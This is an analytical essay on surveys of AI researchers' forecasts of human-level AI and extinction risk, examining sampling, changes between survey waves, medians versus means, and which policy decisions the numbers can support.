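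Her answers are consistent, but a critic could call them odd. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, far more than fake videos could plausibly cause. Anyone who ranked dangers by multiplying probability by harm would name extinction. People may instead worry more about harms that are near, visible and within their power to reduce. Or she may have given the 10% only to answer a survey question, and never relied on it as a belief. The earlier signs of haste make the second explanation plausible for many respondents, but answers to an open question can't show which is right.

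Open questions record what comes to mind first, which depends on recent news and on what colleagues are discussing. A person who writes "fake news" may think just as much about three other dangers without mentioning them. ESPAI's closed questions avoid this problem because everyone considers the same scenarios. But they can't show that about 5% of researchers worry most about hype, or that another 5% worry most about the public's poor understanding of AI.

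### What interviews add

Interviews let researchers explain their views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 people, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. The main topic was whether AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own development.

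Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is not an estimate of how many AI researchers hold that view, because every interview was about automated AI research and the 182 people invited were chosen largely for their connection to the subject. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops, several of which were on self-improving or research-capable AI. The other ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from a training programme in AI safety. The focus on this subject may explain why the result differs from the answers to the open question, in which the most common worries were malicious use, misuse and misinformation.

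The interviews are valuable for the reasons people gave. Many participants expected companies to keep their most capable research systems to themselves. Participants mentioned in 12 interviews that releasing such a system would help competitors, and in 10 that computing power is scarce and may be worth more inside the company. As a reason for release, participants in 10 interviews mentioned companies' need for revenue and investment. One start-up founder argued that researchers think about superintelligence while their employers have to raise another $20 billion every year. Two people could disagree about all of this and still give the same probability of catastrophe, but they would want quite different safeguards.

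Even in interviews, the counts depend on how the answers are sorted. Field and colleagues report in their summary that 17 of the 25 interviewees expected advanced systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use. Their chart covers the 20 people with a clear view on a similar question. Only half of them are in the group that expects companies to keep such models internal, and people with more qualified views are in a separate group. Claude, an AI system, helped sort the answers for the chart.

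In the interviews, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI capabilities than researchers at the leading companies, whom ESPAI mostly misses. The interviews included only eleven current or former company researchers, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a survey with more of them would find a higher expectation of rapid change. Their estimates of extinction risk might not be higher.

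### Researchers beside safety leaders and the public

Answers to the extinction question also depend on which experts respond. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a similar question before a summit on the subject. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Nobody answered below 5%, the median among AI researchers in 2023.

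This difference is partly due to selection, since people who consider the risk negligible rarely make a career of reducing it. But high estimates aren't confined to people who work on safety. In ESPAI's 2024 wave, about 390 answers, or 26% of the total, were at or above the safety leaders' median. That share is far larger than the one in ten respondents in the previous wave who said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

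The safety leaders also distinguished between how likely a risk was and how much priority it should get. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. They leaned slightly towards spending less than at present on preventing takeover by AI systems themselves. This does not necessarily mean they thought the danger was small, because the question was about changes to existing spending and some may have thought the work was already well funded.

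The general public is more pessimistic than researchers about AI's benefits. In 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 people it classed as AI experts and a sample of American adults. According to Portfolio, 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares its own survey with Pew's, reports much lower figures of 33% for practitioners and 10% for the public. In both surveys the specialists were about three times as likely as the public to be favourable. The share of specialists who are optimistic seems to depend heavily on whom a survey includes and what it asks, while the gap between specialists and the public is more dependable.

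AI researchers and the public agree more about AI's harms than about its benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their respondents with the British public, using a government survey from 2023. From a list of possible harms, both groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. But 28% of the public thought the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers, and 36% of the public saw no way in which AI could improve people's lives, while fewer than 1% of the researchers said the same. Pew similarly found that the public and experts both wanted more regulation, although their hopes for AI differed.

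Members of the public are gloomier than experts even though they generally expect slower progress. Portfolio reports that the public predicted less progress than experts on 71% of the questions in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. For example, the median member of the public expected generative AI to assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, compared with 18% for experts.

The public seems much more cautious than researchers about the pace of AI development. In a 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The 34% of ESPAI respondents who preferred a slower pace had answered almost two years earlier, and their question was which speed would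 make them most hopeful if every project in the world changed speed together. Some of the thirty-point difference may reflect the events of those two years or the wording, so the difference doesn't show how far apart researchers and the public are today.

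## What does a change from one survey to the next show?

Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast date for HLMI in ESPAI moved 19 years closer, and the share of researchers who wanted more AI safety research rose from half to almost three-quarters. The median answer to the extinction question doubled in one year. The title of AI Impacts' latest results refers to one such change, describing advanced AI as "sooner than we thought".

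The table gives the main figures for all four waves. Each date is when the forecast probability reaches 50%, and the extinction figures are for the general version of the question. An asterisk marks a figure that isn't strictly comparable with the one above it.

| Wave | HLMI date | FAOL date | Extinction, median | Extinction, mean | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | no question yet | no question yet | 49% |
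| 2022 | 2059 | 2164* | 5% | 15.7% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2047* | 2116* | 5%* | 16.2%* | 70%* |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% | 18.3% | 72% |

The whole 2023 row has asterisks because AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues that year, up from two. Grace and colleagues also revised their code and data cleaning, which moved the 2022 survey's date for HLMI from 2059 to 2060, so they describe the fall to 2047 as 13 years. The first FAOL date is approximate because it comes from the rounded figure of 120 years in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey has no row. They reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of their data is therefore not directly comparable.

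### What subtraction removes

Suppose the wording of a question makes everyone answer ten years too late. The date from any one wave is then ten years out, but so is the date from the next wave, and the difference between them is correct. The same holds for an error caused by who replies. For a single wave:

average answer = average belief in the field + effect of wording + effect of who replies + noise

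Subtracting one wave from the next gives:

change in answers = change in belief + change in effect of wording + change in effect of who replies + noise from both waves

If AI Impacts asks the same question of the same kind of researcher, and worried and unworried researchers are each as likely to reply as before, the second and third terms are zero, however large the errors in each survey were. So the change between two surveys can be more reliable than the result of either one.

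Subtracting one survey's result from the next removes only errors of a constant size, though, and some of ESPAI's errors look more like constant multiples. Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier, as if researchers had changed their minds almost four times as much about jobs as about tasks. But the waits shrank by similar proportions. The wait for HLMI fell 37%, from 38 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell 35%, from 142 years to 93. Whatever makes people give later dates for jobs seems to multiply the wait by about four in both surveys, and dividing one survey's wait by the other's cancels that multiple. It is therefore safer to say that the wait fell by about a third in the 2023 survey than to say that the date moved by 13 years or 48.

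Neither method makes the comparison between 2016 and 2022 reliable. The forecast wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 38, while the wait for FAOL rose from about 120 years to 142. The two questions ask about nearly the same thing, but their answers moved in opposite directions, so neither change is good evidence that researchers had changed their minds.

Even the HLMI figures for that period can be read in two ways, because the predicted date barely moved while the wait until that date became seven years shorter. If respondents choose a number of years rather than a date, as Alexander suspects, the shorter wait was a real revision.

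### The conditions, wave by wave

AI Impacts has kept the wording almost constant. In 2023 it showed some respondents a version of the safety question with one more example, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models, but their answers didn't differ significantly from those of the other respondents.

Respondents to the safety question say whether society should give safety research more or less priority than it does now, and the current level may have changed between surveys. If it was higher in 2024 than in 2016, a researcher who answered "more" both times wanted a higher level of priority the second time. The rise from 49% to 72% in the share wanting more priority may then understate the change in opinion. By the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 20 points of that 23-point rise had occurred, and the share answering "much more" had risen from 14% to 33%.

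Comparisons between different surveys usually fail because both the wording and the respondents differ. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In ESPAI's 2024 wave, 34% preferred a slower pace. Support for slowing down may have jumped in those two years, but ESPAI's slowest option was "much slower", with no option to stop, so some of the difference would appear even if nobody had changed their mind.

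The move from two venues to six can't explain much of the 13-year fall, because researchers from the original two venues gave answers similar to those of the whole sample.

But the people surveyed from the same venues change over time. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half had entered it since 2018. If established researchers always say 2060 and newcomers always say 2040, the average date moves from 2056 to 2050 when newcomers grow from 20% of the field to 50%, even though nobody has revised a forecast. The field's average opinion has then changed, but the change isn't evidence that researchers learned anything. Turnover can't have mattered much over the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 waves, but it could account for a good deal of the change over the eight years from 2016 to 2024.

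The third condition, an unchanged tendency to reply, is the hardest to check. The response rate was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The drop from 2023 to 2024 may be a little smaller than it looks, because the 15% leaves out addresses that bounced. With those included, the 2023 rate was just under 14%.

A falling response rate does no harm if all kinds of researcher drop out equally. If they don't, even a slight bias in who replies could account for a small change between surveys, though it would take a much stronger bias to overturn the level. When the three versions of the 2023 extinction question are combined, about 47% of answers are 10% or above, compared with 51% in 2024. Suppose opinion didn't change, and worried researchers (those answering 10% or above) were as likely as the rest to reply in 2023. To produce the 2024 figure, they would need to have been only about 1.2 times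 as likely to reply that year, with a response rate of nearly 11% against just over 9% for the rest. They would have to be around nine times as likely to reply for such views to be rare in the field.

The shift in the HLMI date from 2047 to 2042 is harder to explain by a change in the mix of respondents, at least for the groups that AI Impacts has measured. The largest known difference between groups is that people with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than others. Their share of the sample would have to rise by about 45 percentage points to move the average by five years.

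### A median that doubled

On the general version of the extinction question, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The change in the median alone doesn't show that researchers now think the risk is twice as high.

In 2023, 47% of the answers to this version were 10% or above, so the median was already close to the border. Take a hundred researchers who match that figure, and let four of them move from 5% to 10%:

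| Answer | Researchers before | Researchers after |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 30 | 30 |
| 5% | 23 | 19 |
| 10% | 17 | 21 |
| Above 10% | 30 | 30 |

The median of a hundred answers, ranked by size, is the midpoint between the 50th and 51st. Before four people change their answers, 53 answers are below 10%, so the middle two are both 5%. Afterwards, 49 are below 10%, so the middle two are both 10%. The median has doubled and the mean has risen by 0.2 points, although 96 people gave the same answer both times.

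The real mean rose by 2.1 points, which is more than in this example, but the larger rise doesn't require more people to have changed their answers. If the same four had jumped from 5% to 57.5%, the mean would have risen by 2.1 points and the median would still be 10%. Many people each becoming slightly more worried could also produce these figures, so the median and the mean don't show which happened.

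The rise in the mean could also be chance. Subtraction doesn't remove noise, because the noise in one wave is independent of the noise in the other, and the margins of error combine:

margin for the change = √(margin₁² + margin₂²)

The 2023 answers had a standard deviation of 23 points, so their mean has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. If half of the 1,489 answers in 2024 were to the general version of the question, as in 2023, and they varied as much as the 2023 answers, the margin for 2024 would be about 1.7 points. The margin of error for the change between the two years would then be about 2.1 points, the same size as the change itself.

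Other answers from the same two waves don't suggest that the field became twice as worried. The share who rated false information a substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% to 83%, and for the manipulation of public opinion it fell from 79% to 77%. The share who preferred a slower pace of development stayed at about a third, but Portfolio reports that the share of respondents who chose "much slower", the most drastic option, rose from 5% to 9%. That rise fits the idea that a small group became much more alarmed, but it doesn't prove it.

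A median can also stay the same while opinions change. AI Impacts asks every respondent how likely HLMI is to have extremely bad long-run effects, and the median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. But the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share answering at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, a ten-point fall in that share is very unlikely to be due to chance. Anyone who followed only the medians would have missed this decline and then reported a doubling in 2024, for which the evidence is much weaker.

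### Asking the same people again

Only a survey that returns to the same people can show who changed their mind, and Zhang and colleagues ran one in 2019. They wrote to all 352 respondents from the first ESPAI wave and repeated the original HLMI question. Of the 84 who replied, 49 could be matched to their 2016 answers. The group's forecast date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

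Forty-nine people is a very small sample for a question on which individual answers differ by decades. If each person's date typically moved 50 years earlier or later, the average change would have a margin of error of about 14 years either way, as large as the shift Zhang and colleagues found.

The result still casts doubt on the apparent stability of forecasts from fresh samples. The researchers whom Zhang and colleagues first contacted in 2019 put human-level AI in 2060, only two years later than the date Zhang and colleagues calculated for the whole 2016 wave, 2058. But the new group's milestone was easier, because it required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, whereas HLMI covers every task. An easier milestone should come sooner, so the similar dates may hide a shift towards later forecasts like the one in the panel.

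AI Impacts got 2061 rather than 2058 from the same answers because it combined them by a different method. A reader who compared the 2061 in one paper with the 2060 in the other would be mixing this difference in method with any change in opinion.

People who don't reply also cause a problem for a panel, but a milder one. Only 14% of those who answered again had a first degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. This probably made the panel's forecast dates too late in both years, but subtracting one year's dates from the other's removes that error unless Asian-educated researchers revised their views differently from others.

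AI Impacts prepared a larger comparison in 2022. It contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or the one by Zhang and colleagues and gave them the questions they had seen before. Its account of the 2022 results describes this matched panel but reports no findings from it.

Matching people's answers across two surveys shows who changed their answers, as well as how far the average moved. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* matched 89 people in a Harvard audience who answered the extinction question both before and after a talk on the dangers of advanced AI. Their average rose by about six points. 33% of them raised their answers, 7% lowered them and 61% kept them the same. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% raised their answers and nobody lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answers, and two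 lowered them. If AI researchers who have thought little about extinction are as easy to move, one memorable event could shift a survey's results. But the audience answered again straight after the talk, so the poll can't show how long the change lasted.

LEAP also surveys a standing panel. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the project tracks the accuracy of its forecasts over time. When a panellist revises a forecast, the Forecasting Research Institute can later see whether the new answer was closer to the outcome than the old one. It can also see whether experts and the public reacted to the same news in the same way. But regular forecasting gives panellists practice that most researchers never get, so their revisions may become less typical of the field.

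### Learning or a change of mood

The fall in the HLMI date from 2060 to 2047 is the largest in the series, and it happened during what AI Impacts calls "an eventful fourteen months". OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Google and Anthropic released rival systems. Many researchers and executives signed two public letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. The new systems were evidence of what AI could do, while the letters and the news coverage mainly affected what people were talking about. Since all of this happened between the same two surveys, we can't tell from the timing whether forecasts changed because researchers had new evidence or because the mood had changed.

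If respondents learned from events, they should have revised most the forecasts that those events were relevant to, whereas a change in general mood should have moved all forecasts in the same direction. Of the 32 narrow tasks in both surveys, 21 were forecast to arrive earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. The expected wait for an AI that can write a bestselling novel, which is close to what language models do, fell by more than half. This looks like learning, as does the direction of the change, because the 2022 respondents had underestimated language models and had good reason to bring those dates forward.

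Fear doesn't seem to have driven the change, since the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell in the same period. Excitement is harder to rule out. A one-year shift in the task forecasts seems a weak reason to cut 13 years from the HLMI forecast and 48 from the FAOL forecast, and the similar proportional fall in both suggests that respondents simply felt everything was closer. On the other hand, the median chance that technological progress would speed up tenfold within two years of HLMI was 20% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. If respondents had been very excited, it might have risen, although a median that falls on a popular round number can stay the same even when many answers change.

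The HLMI date moved another five years earlier in 2024. A passing mood would probably have faded and let the date drift back, so this counts slightly in favour of learning. The evidence is weak because impressive products and alarming headlines also kept coming, and they could have sustained the mood.

More waves would allow another check. Let p be someone's probability that HLMI will exist by 2047. If that person is using all the available evidence, they can't already know which way they will revise p next:

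expected value of the next p = present p

The survey's average for this probability was below 50% in 2022, 50% in 2023 and above 50% in 2024. Two changes in the same direction could easily be chance, but a long run of them would suggest that researchers adjust their estimates too slowly to new evidence.

AI Impacts could fairly cheaply collect data that could settle whether answers changed because of mood or because researchers had learned something. It could invite random groups of researchers in different weeks, so that some answered just before a major release and others just after. If the answers jumped after the release and returned to their old level a month later, the jump was probably due to mood. It could also survey the same people in consecutive waves and ask those whose answers had changed why. Someone who had learned something should be able to name a result that surprised them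 and say which of their other forecasts it affected.

### Expectations that matter even when they are wrong

Economists have a similar difficulty with inflation. The University of Michigan regularly asks American households how much they expect prices to rise over the next year. Their answers are often wrong, usually too high, but central banks follow them because expectations can affect behaviour. A person who expects prices to jump may buy a car now or ask for a larger pay rise, and if enough people do so, prices may rise faster. So a sudden change in the answers is worth knowing about even if the level is too high.

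Researchers' expectations could matter in the same way. A doctoral student who expects HLMI in 18 years may choose a different subject from one who expects it in 45, and a researcher who becomes more worried may move into safety work. A shift in survey answers could then help explain where talent is going, whether or not HLMI arrives in 2042. These choices could also make the forecasts less accurate. If growing worry leads to more safety research and that research reduces the risk, estimates that were reasonable at the time will later look too high.

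The comparison with household surveys is weakest on the link between answers and behaviour. Economists can compare households' expectations with what they buy and what wages they ask for. ESPAI doesn't record what its respondents do afterwards, and many who see a serious risk of extinction don't want AI to slow down, so a higher estimate of that risk may change very little about how a researcher works.

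ESPAI is also much slower than the Michigan survey, which publishes figures every month, within weeks of the interviews. AI Impacts has completed four waves in eight years and took 21 months to publish the latest. With a delay that long, a central bank would be setting interest rates by what households expected almost two years earlier.

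## Which policy decisions can rest on the survey numbers?

Some uses of ESPAI don't require researchers to be right about the future. In the 2024 wave, 72% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority, but they split almost evenly over the pace of development. A government drafting a law on AI can therefore expect broad support from researchers for prioritizing safety research and disagreement over pace, even if every date and probability in the survey turns out to be wrong. To decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, however, it needs a probability it can trust.

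| Decision | What the decision requires of the answers | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a measure against the risk is worth its cost | The probability is roughly right | Forecast |
| When a safeguard must be ready | The dates are roughly right, especially the early ones | Forecast |
| Whether a risk exceeds a legal limit | The probability is on the correct side of the limit | Forecast |
| Whether to investigate a concern or fund research on it | Many informed people really have the concern | Opinion |
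| Whom to consult, and about what | The answers show where the profession agrees and disagrees | Opinion |
| How researchers will receive a rule | Respondents resemble the people the rule affects, and will keep their views once they have read it | Opinion |

The surveys also have limits as evidence of researchers' opinions. A licensing rule for the most advanced systems would mainly affect staff at the leading AI companies, most of whom ESPAI doesn't reach. The question about pace was also about all projects worldwide changing speed together, so respondents who preferred a slower pace might still oppose a law that slowed only their own country.

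An inquiry into a danger makes sense only if the people who worry about it might be right, so the case for one depends slightly on reading the surveys as forecasts. But an inquiry costs little and is meant to find out whether the worry is justified, so it can start without accurate probabilities.

### One formula, two decisions

A measure that removes a tenth of a risk is worth its cost C if

p × 0.1 × L > C

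where p is the probability of the catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause. The measure breaks even when p equals C / (0.1 × L).

An invented country of 50 million people values preventing one death at $4 million, much as a transport ministry does when it decides whether to make a road safer. Losing the whole population would count as a loss of $200 trillion. If the probability of that loss is p, removing a tenth of the risk is worth p × $20 trillion. The government is considering a $5 billion programme of safety research and a delay to advanced AI that would cost $1.2 trillion in lost growth. In this example, each would remove a tenth of the risk.

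| Probability of catastrophe | Value of removing a tenth of the risk | Research programme, $5 billion | Delay, $1.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 billion | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 2% | $400 billion | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 10% | $2 trillion | Worth it | Worth it |

The research programme breaks even if the probability of the risk is 0.025%. If researchers say 10% and the right figure is 0.1%, they have overstated the risk a hundredfold, but the programme is still worth its cost. The delay breaks even at 6%, so the government has to know whether the probability is above or below 6%.

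ESPAI doesn't settle whether the delay is justified. The 2023 answers to the general extinction question had a median of 5%, which counts against the delay, and a mean of 16.2%, which counts in favour. Someone who thought each respondent equally likely to have the right probability should use the mean, because the expected loss is proportional to that probability. But careless high answers distort the mean more than the median. In the earlier example of a hundred hurried researchers, the mean was almost double what any of them believed.

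Economists who model AI risk have the same difficulty, because they must choose a value for p. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from well-known experts that range from 0% to almost 100%, and calls its own inputs "rough numerical guesses". With a range that wide, the calculation can justify either accepting or rejecting the delay.

The formula also requires an estimate of how much of the risk a measure would remove, which ESPAI doesn't collect. If the research programme removed only a thousandth of the risk, it would break even at 2.5% and no longer be a safe choice. For this reason, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the research organisation RAND published, recommends asking forecasters conditional questions. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening has little basis for judging whether a given policy would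 change that chance.

It is also unclear what respondents assume about policy when they answer. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, illustrated the problem with an asteroid. If everyone is sure that humanity would deflect the asteroid, the probability of extinction is near zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection. Similarly, if a researcher answers 5% because they expect governments to act, that figure is too low for a government deciding whether to act.

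### The case against using the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. Their first premise is the political one that a state limiting people's freedom owes them a justification they can't reasonably reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would heavily burden some companies and researchers, who could fairly ask where the probability behind the ban came from.

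A forecaster could justify a risk estimate in three ways, and Narayanan and Kapoor find all of them inadequate for extinction by AI. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past events resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. No comparable theory connects progress in AI with catastrophe.

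That leaves personal judgment, and forecasters' judgments differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, with quartiles of 0.25% and 12%, and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. In the invented country, all four figures would justify the research programme, but only the 12% would justify the delay.

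They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't show whom to believe either, because scoring rules barely penalise people who overstate tiny risks. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that he gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. It would take about a trillion forecasts to show from Brier scores that the first is better.

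That figure is so large because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, and the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1%, the better one would be ahead 19 times in 20 after about 800 questions. A habit of overstating small risks is therefore easier to detect than the essay suggests. But the forecasters would have to show their skill on other kinds of rare event, and it might not carry over to AI.

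Narayanan and Kapoor argue that asking more people doesn't solve the problem, because respondents may share a bias and none of them has a sound basis for an estimate. They suspect that the bias raises the estimates, since people who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it. They conclude that averages from surveys of researchers are "misinformative and should be ignored by policymakers".

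They also doubt that numbers are a good way to communicate concern. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%, which is higher than the median answer in any wave of ESPAI.

Their last warning is about counting everyone who might ever be born as part of the loss, L, as some people do. If that made L a thousand times larger, the delay would break even at 0.006%, and so would any other measure with the same cost and effect. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however small the chance that God exists.

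### The guesses nobody writes down

Grace replies to this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' FAQ. She agrees that the forecasts are probably not very reliable, but says that governments can't avoid guessing. A government that rejects the $1.2 trillion delay as not worth the cost is acting as if the probability were below 6%, even if no one has written that number down. She thinks the stated guesses of many informed people are often better.

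Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice contains such a guess. They oppose restrictions on AI development partly because they expect restrictions to increase the risk of extinction. One reader asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can forecast the risk. The reader also pointed out that if governments should prefer policies that help even when the risk is negligible, they should also check that those policies help when it is high.

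Grace is right that declining to name a probability doesn't get rid of the guess, and other people can examine and attack a stated guess. But Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument on the decision about the delay. That decision requires a probability of extinction accurate to within a few percentage points, and researchers' weak record on narrower tasks gives little reason to trust their figures that far.

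Their argument is much weaker against the research programme, which is worth its cost even at an estimate of 0.1%. They might well support it, because they favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates. Grace doesn't ask governments to act on the exact numbers. She says the answers should often lead to urgent, more careful analysis of the concerns they raise. The two sides therefore disagree less about what governments should do with the survey than their language suggests.

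They differ more on the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want restrictions, so they set aside arguments that forecasters might be underestimating the risk. Someone who thinks AI companies need to justify exposing others to danger would place it on the companies. More accurate surveys wouldn't settle this disagreement about who owes whom a justification.

### Is the profession's opinion evidence of danger?

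A policymaker doesn't have to choose between adopting the survey's probability and ignoring it. The answers can instead serve as one piece of evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how far they should move someone's own estimate:

new odds = old odds × (chance of such answers if AI is dangerous / chance of such answers if AI is safe)

Suppose an official thinks there is a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49, that AI will lead to a catastrophe. If answers like ESPAI's are twice as likely when AI will lead to a catastrophe as when it won't, the odds become 2 to 49, or a 3.9% chance. If the answers are equally likely either way, the estimate should stay at 2%. The answers would have to be more than three times as likely when AI will lead to a catastrophe to move the official past 6%, the point at which the delay breaks even.

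A large sample seems to make a high ratio easy to reach. If each worried answer were only 1% more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one, and people formed their opinions independently, a thousand worried answers would multiply the odds by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and raise the official's probability from 2% to 99.8%.

That result is absurd because researchers don't form their opinions independently. They read the same papers and use the same products. If the thousand people had all taken their views from ten independent sources, each as informative as one independent answer, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.1, and the 2% would become 2.2%.

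Weak forecasting skill shrinks the shift further. If researchers couldn't tell a dangerous world from a safe one at all, they would give the same answers in both and the ratio would be 1. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central concepts of AI safety. Estimates from people who haven't encountered the arguments can't reflect how good those arguments are, which makes the low estimates less informative as well as the high ones.

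The shift is unlikely to be zero, though. Grace argues that if nobody who worked in AI were worried, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured. Anyone who accepts that must also accept that widespread worry is some evidence of danger, because under Bayes' rule, if one result would lower an estimate of the danger, the opposite result has to raise it.

How much the official's view should shift also depends on what the official already knew. Someone who had assumed that no AI researchers worried about extinction might reasonably learn a good deal from ESPAI, but an official who has followed the debate for years has already taken those worries into account and should change their view much less.

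### Planning for an unknown date

When a government should start building a safeguard depends on what chance it will accept of HLMI arriving first. If the safeguard takes six years to build, a government using the 2023 survey's 50% date for HLMI, 2047, would start in 2041 and, by the survey's forecast, have an even chance of being late. A government willing to accept only a 10% chance would use the 10% date, 2027, and should have started in 2021, twenty years earlier. The early part of the curve, which a cautious planner relies on, comes largely from the minority of respondents who gave early dates.

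*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* therefore advises governments not to plan around a single year. It gives the shift towards earlier dates its highest rating for robustness and specific dates its lowest. The ratings measure how consistently a finding appears across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and how independent these methods are, not how accurate they have been. But the review warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so agreement between the methods may partly reflect shared errors. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which RAND researchers checked and revised.

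The review divides policies by how much they depend on when AI transforms the world. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination are useful whether that happens in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near future make sense mainly if it happens early, and waiting to see how the job market changes makes sense mainly if it happens late.

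Governments can often time these date-dependent policies by watching for events instead of relying on a forecast. The review suggests that security measures should respond to what AI systems have shown they can do, even before companies release them, and that help for workers should respond to changes in wages and employment. This works only if governments prepare in advance, because a retraining system can take years to set up.

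Even the supposedly robust policies depend somewhat on the date. The review concedes that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of these preparations won't be finished in time. Preparing too early also has drawbacks that are hard to see, such as rules that small companies can't afford to follow, or research that nobody attempts because of those rules. C should include these drawbacks, because leaving them out makes the downside of almost any precaution look small.

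### How official reports use the surveys

The *International AI Safety Report* is the main scientific assessment of AI risk written for governments. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). That edition cites the 2023 wave of ESPAI and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* as evidence that experts disagree about how likely and how severe a loss of control over AI would be.

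This claim relies only on reading the survey as a measure of opinion, and it is about as safe as any claim drawn from the survey could be. Only 15% of invited researchers responded to that wave, so the share of all those invited who see a risk of at least 10% could be anywhere from about 7% to 92%, but researchers would disagree at either extreme. However, the claim gives governments little help in deciding how much to spend. The report makes no policy recommendations and describes the difficulty as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work and waiting may leave society exposed.

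Bengio and colleagues use other sources for the future of AI capabilities. One is work by the Forecasting Research Institute, including a pilot study of whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made between 2018 and 2024. The median probability was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. They also present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which range from stalled progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. The analysis treats all four as plausible and doesn't choose one to plan around.

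The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) conveyed researchers' concern by citing a public statement, signed by several hundred researchers and developers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A signature shows that someone takes the danger seriously without implying a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the statement, but they prefer its bluntness to numbers used merely to signal concern.

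*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the first edition on how widely expert opinion varies, in a section on research to assess the risk of losing control. Disagreement among experts is a good reason to fund such research, whichever side turns out to be right.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also uses ESPAI carefully. It cites the survey as evidence that many researchers think a loss of control could be as severe as human extinction, and adds that opinions vary on how likely this is.

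### A survey built for setting priorities

Unlike ESPAI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts, was designed to show which of many dangers a government should deal with first. Its participants judged the likelihood and severity of each risk, who was most vulnerable to it, and who should deal with it.

Ranking risks requires less accuracy than measuring them. If every expert doubled every probability, the order would stay the same. But participants rated only the risks they knew about, so a different group of 34 to 163 people rated each risk. If specialists in weapons exaggerate the dangers of their subject more than specialists in privacy do, weapons will rank too high. The severity scores of the top five risks also ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little.

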